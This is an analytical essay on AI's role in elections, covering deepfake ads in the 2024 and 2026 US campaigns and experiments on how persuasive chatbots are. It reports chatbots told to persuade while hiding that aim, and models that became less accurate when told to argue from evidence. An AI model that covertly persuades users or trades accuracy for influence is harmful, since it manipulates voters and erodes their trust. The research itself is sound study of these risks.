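Nearly half of the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and the predicted disaster did not happen. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire did receive automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting, and Donald Trump circulated an AI-generated picture of Taylor Swift endorsing him, which she publicly corrected. But the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results, according to Tech Policy Press. The fact-checking site PolitiFact also concluded that AI had played no outsized role in spreading misinformation in the American election, where people trying to mislead voters still relied largely on staged or misrepresented images.

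This is strong evidence against predictions of a catastrophe in that year. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because a small shift would have been nearly impossible to detect. Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes the general point that it is hard to trace a change in the output of an already complex process back to AI. Attention also went mostly to national candidates. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* describes an archive of AI political content that researchers built partly to cover lower-level races, where some had suggested AI might matter more.

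Another reason for caution is that American campaigns had hardly used AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, puts spending on AI-generated or AI-enhanced advertisements in the 2024 elections at only $50,000. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. The 2024 elections therefore showed what happened when outsiders and a few politicians experimented with AI, but provided almost no evidence of what a well-funded party could do with it.

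### The 2026 midterms

That restraint had ended by the 2026 midterm campaign. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted 33 AI advertisements by May and 164 by early September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported 220 by mid-October, at a cost of at least $137 million. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put total spending at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups ran 90 per cent of the advertisements.

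These are minimum figures, because the Wesleyan researchers looked for disclaimers, press reports and visible signs of AI, and so missed advertisements that had none of these. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and 69 per cent of the AI advertisements they had found by September carried none. Even so, Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put spending on all advertising for the cycle at more than 7 billion dollars by late October, so the known AI advertisements accounted for less than 3 per cent of identified spending.

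One of the most frequent targets was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an ad in which a fabricated Talarico read posts from X. PolitiFact found that he had written the posts but had never made the recording. In June Governor Greg Abbott shared a picture that seemed to show Talarico as a woman. Later attack ads portrayed Talarico as a radical who defaced Bibles and supported sex-change surgery for minors.

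Talarico made the fakes an issue in his own campaign. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes a spot in which he walked through a warehouse of televisions showing the Republican advertisements and denied their claims one by one. Another of his advertisements carried the line "Made by humans, not AI." Advertisers spent about 185 million dollars on the race from 28 September to 25 October, and only about 30 per cent of that favoured him.

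He won, and Republicans also lost many other races. NPR headlined its report *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

Talarico's victory shows that a candidate can win despite a stream of deepfakes, but it doesn't show that the deepfakes changed no votes. If, hypothetically, they lowered his vote share by one percentage point while the national mood raised it by five, he would have won comfortably even though the advertisements worked. The national pattern is even harder to interpret because nearly all the AI advertisements came from one party. A bad year for that party would make them look useless whatever their effect.

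It also matters what AI advertisements are compared with. A strategist wants to know whether an AI advertisement works better than an ordinary one that costs the same, while someone worried about manipulation wants to know whether it works at all. An AI advertisement could persuade people without doing better than an ordinary one. Only a randomised experiment, or a comparison of similar places like the one on Fox News, could answer either question. Conventional advertisements have had small effects in randomised experiments, so the headline is probably close to the truth about the average voter, but those experiments are better evidence for it than the election results are.

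Counts of advertisements also leave out conversations. The Wesleyan list covers broadcast television, internet television and other digital advertising, so it would not include AI systems that call or text voters and respond to what they say. American campaigns had tried such systems before the 2024 election. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI caller named Ashley to talk by telephone with thousands of voters. Daniels lost the primary, but neither her loss nor Talarico's win shows how much the AI caller or the deepfakes persuaded voters.

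### Doubt about true evidence

Even if AI persuaded no one of a falsehood, it could do harm by leading people to stop believing things that are true. In August 2024 Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a picture of the crowd at one of her rallies. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own photographs. The crowd was not reflected in the side of Harris's plane because the plane was angled away from it, but people who believed Trump cited the missing reflection as evidence (Atlantic Council, 2024). Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty politician can gain from such doubts, which can arise without any deepfake if the public knows that deepfakes exist.

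Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that AI adds much here. They note that by 2017 Trump had already questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, a real recording of him, and they think partisanship and prior trust in the speaker matter more than whether a forgery is technically plausible. That is reasonable for a famous politician, since most people have already made up their minds about him, but less convincing for an unknown official or a witness with a phone video, because the audience has little else to judge by.

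Some of the evidence that reassures sceptics about persuasion also gives reason to worry that people will reject the truth. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. Excessive scepticism helps voters resist false claims but also makes it easier to convince them that true ones are false. Voters could have mistaken the advertisement in which a fabricated Talarico read his real posts for a genuine video, and those who learned that it was fake might well have concluded that the posts were too.

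## Does conversation with AI escape the limits found for mass media?

Most of the sceptics' evidence comes from advertisements, which cannot respond to people, and from canvassers, who reach few of them. A chatbot could respond to each person and still reach many. Researchers have therefore run large experiments in which people discuss politics with an AI instructed to change their minds, and the immediate effects are mostly larger than those of campaign messages. Whether that would matter in an election depends on how long the effects last and how many people would have such a conversation without being paid.

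### Conversations and fixed messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Other participants read a 200-word message by the model instead of talking with it. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52 per cent more persuasive with its GPT-4.5, a difference of about three points in each case.

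In two American studies, however, Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that neither interactive nor tailored AI messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025). Hackenburg's group had enough participants to detect a three-point difference that a smaller study could miss. The two teams largely agree on tailoring. When Hackenburg's group gave models each participant's details, such as existing opinions, age and party, the effect grew by only 0.43 points on average. Instructions to supply facts and evidence helped more, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but they also made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right under these instructions and 78 per cent under other instructions.

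Opinions about policies may be easier to move than loyalty to a candidate. In a 2025 study by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, more than 2,000 Americans talked with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. David Rand, a senior author, told *Scientific American* that this moved people "a couple of percentage points" on a 100-point scale of preference ("AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion"). The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, and largest among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. That fits the older finding that campaigns persuade more people when voters get less guidance from party labels.

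Rand thought the American effect was substantially bigger than an advertisement's, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) points out that his team took its figures for advertisements from earlier studies with different participants. Kalla's group had already compared chatbots with videos directly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that randomly assigned some 10,400 people to talk with a chatbot, watch a political video or watch something unrelated. The chatbots, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, did no better than the political videos, which in the second experiment were real campaign advertisements.

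Newer models did better. In August 2025 the group tested four of them on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and an advertisement raised it by 13.5. The advertisement's effect is a reason for caution about the chatbots' result. Experiments on presidential advertisements had found almost no effect, so if 30 to 60 seconds of video can raise support by 13.5 points, opinion on this question must be easy to change in a survey, whether by a chatbot or an advertisement.

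AI can also affect what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used AI models to ask British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The increase came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause, which is closer to what Lazarsfeld's group called activation than to conversion. Success at changing opinions did not predict success at getting signatures. Instructing the models to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing minds, but the worst of eight for getting people to sign.

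### Debaters and canvassers

A test of superhuman persuasion has to compare AI with the best human persuaders, not with a short advertisement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made this comparison, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. A website randomly paired each participant with a human or an AI, without revealing which, for a typed conversation that usually lasted about 15 minutes. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policy proposals, while a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

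The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers also ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. All effects below are in points on a 0–100 scale.

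| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human. The AI was superhuman at this task in the sense that it beat the best humans the researchers could recruit, but just over half of the initial opponents who talked with it still did not support the proposal.

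The second experiment helps to explain the lead. Forty-three debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved opinion, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words in less than a second, whereas debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its whole lead over the coached debaters.

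This suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much it could write rather than from a subtler understanding of people. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with the persuasive effect. Accuracy hardly mattered, because participants mostly could not tell which claims were wrong. But more evidence does not always help. When Chen, Kalla and Le instructed models to argue from information, Claude became more persuasive and GPT-5 became much less persuasive. The website also prevented people from pasting in text, so a campaigner who could paste prepared paragraphs might have narrowed the gap with the AI.

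In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these gains did not last. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero, and neither AI nor canvassers still had a detectable effect on giving. The researchers had not published a plan for this follow-up in advance, but its results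 agree with earlier ones. In the 2025 experiments with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. Chen's group found that a gain of about 13 percentage points shrank to about 5 in five weeks, for both the chatbot and the video.

The effects of AI persuasion therefore fade, as those of canvassing do, though they start out larger. A campaign could partly avoid the problem by holding its conversations in the week before a vote. It might also talk to the same voters repeatedly, but it is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

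### Who would have the conversation?

Chen's group estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional advertising. The higher chatbot figure is based on advertisements they bought on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, which cost $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of the AI. They assumed that one conversation in twenty would produce a lasting change of opinion, as in their survey. These estimates are for persuading someone to support a policy, not to change their vote.

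The comparison is less favourable to chatbots than it looks. The researchers had asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect measured in a survey would persist in the real world. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 per cent, and did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, advertising would cost about 7 dollars per persuaded voter. However, the estimate is based on older models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, and later ones persuade more people per conversation.

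It was also hard to find people willing to chat. Of 8,253 users who saw an advertisement offering a dollar for a chat, 73 (less than 1 per cent) wrote at least two messages.

How far persuasive conversations shift an electorate's average opinion depends on how many people have them. Suppose one conversation moves a person 13 points at first and 1.9 points months later, as in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, and nobody else's opinion changes. The average shift is then the share of people reached multiplied by the shift per person. If 2 per cent of the electorate have one such conversation, the average shift is 0.26 points at first (0.02 × 13) and about 0.04 points months later. If 50 per cent do, it is 6.5 points at first and 0.95 points months later.

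These figures are points on an opinion scale and don't translate directly into votes, since someone who moves from 20 to 33 on a 100-point scale still opposes the proposal. It is probably also harder to change people's minds about candidates than about policies. Lin's team found a shift of about two points in the United States, so reaching half the electorate would move average preference by about one point. The example also leaves out rival campaigns with their own chatbots, and paid participants may not resemble voters. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, participants paid through a survey platform seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who came through Meta.

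Some campaigns now text voters with AI, and the figure for such a campaign is likely to be much closer to 2 per cent than to 50. The company behind a popular assistant could reach far more people, because hundreds of millions talk to chatbots every week, but someone who asks for a recipe has not agreed to fifteen minutes of political argument.

Voters may also resent being contacted by AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described campaign contacts to 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain. In both countries, people judged contact by AI less acceptable than contact by a human, trusted the organisation behind it less, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. The researchers did not find a similarly consistent drop in willingness to take part, so some people might disapprove of the chatbot but talk to it anyway.

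### Is a chatbot more like a friend or a broadcast?

Lazarsfeld and his colleagues found personal influence stronger than radio or print. Limited effects may therefore not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot holds a conversation and so resembles a friend more than a broadcast. This is an inference, since none of these experiments compared a chatbot with a friend, but it can be checked against the reasons Lazarsfeld's group gave for why friends were persuasive.

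They thought a friend could change approach when someone resisted. A chatbot can do that too, and the advantage of conversation over a fixed message suggests that it helps. But the AI was more persuasive than skilled humans because it gave more information, which makes it more like a newspaper than a friend in that respect. A friend could also reach people who ignored the campaign. A chatbot is less able to do this because people have to open it or accept its invitation, and hardly anyone accepted the one on Meta.

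Finally, a friend does not usually seem to be selling anything, and chatbots are much less persuasive when people know that they are trying to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and hide that aim. It moved people who saw no notice by 12.6 points, and people who saw a label identifying it as AI by 13.1. Nearly everyone in both groups knew that it was AI. Among people who also read its instructions, the shift was only 6.3 points. Since August 2026, the European Union has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI. On this evidence, that requirement will do little to protect users from persuasion.

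Even a vague warning can make a chatbot less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. The warning didn't reveal which side the chatbot would take, but it cut the change in opinion by about 46 per cent. A chatbot therefore shares this advantage with a friend mainly while its users are not thinking about its purpose, which a dishonest operator has no reason to mention.

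A friend also has a history with the person and will remain in their life. Hackenburg's group acknowledge that AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience knows and trusts. On present evidence, a chatbot is more like an unusually well-informed canvasser than a friend, and canvassers have had little success persuading voters in general elections.

### The stimulus–response objection

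Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object to how researchers study AI persuasion. They argue that an experiment that exposes people to a persuader and then measures their attitudes treats persuasion as an individual's reaction to a stimulus. The hypodermic needle model makes the same assumption, which communication scholars have spent decades challenging. The paper is mainly about chatbots that try to talk people out of false beliefs, but the objection applies equally to experiments on political persuasion.

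They support it with transcripts from a 2024 study in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible, and one wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." An average change in belief does not show why these people resisted or whether some of them became more convinced. The authors add that a chatbot writes something different in every conversation, so researchers do not control the treatment they are testing.

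However, random assignment does not require identical treatments or a passive audience. Canvassers say something different at every door, and an experiment can still measure the effect of sending them. The experiments with warnings and disclosures are good evidence that audiences are active, because a chatbot with the same instructions persuaded people about half as much once they had reason to be suspicious. The variation between conversations does make it risky to generalise from one model or set of instructions to another, as the opposite reactions of Claude and GPT-5 illustrate.

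The objection is stronger where it concerns isolation. A participant hears from one persuader, gets no reply from the other side and gives an opinion alone, whereas a voter goes home to a family and sees the opponent's advertisements. Most of the effect had gone by the ten-month follow-up, after participants had returned to ordinary life. We cannot tell from this follow-up whether friends, opposing arguments or forgetting removed it. To find out, researchers would have to interview the same people several times in between, much as Lazarsfeld's team did in Erie County.
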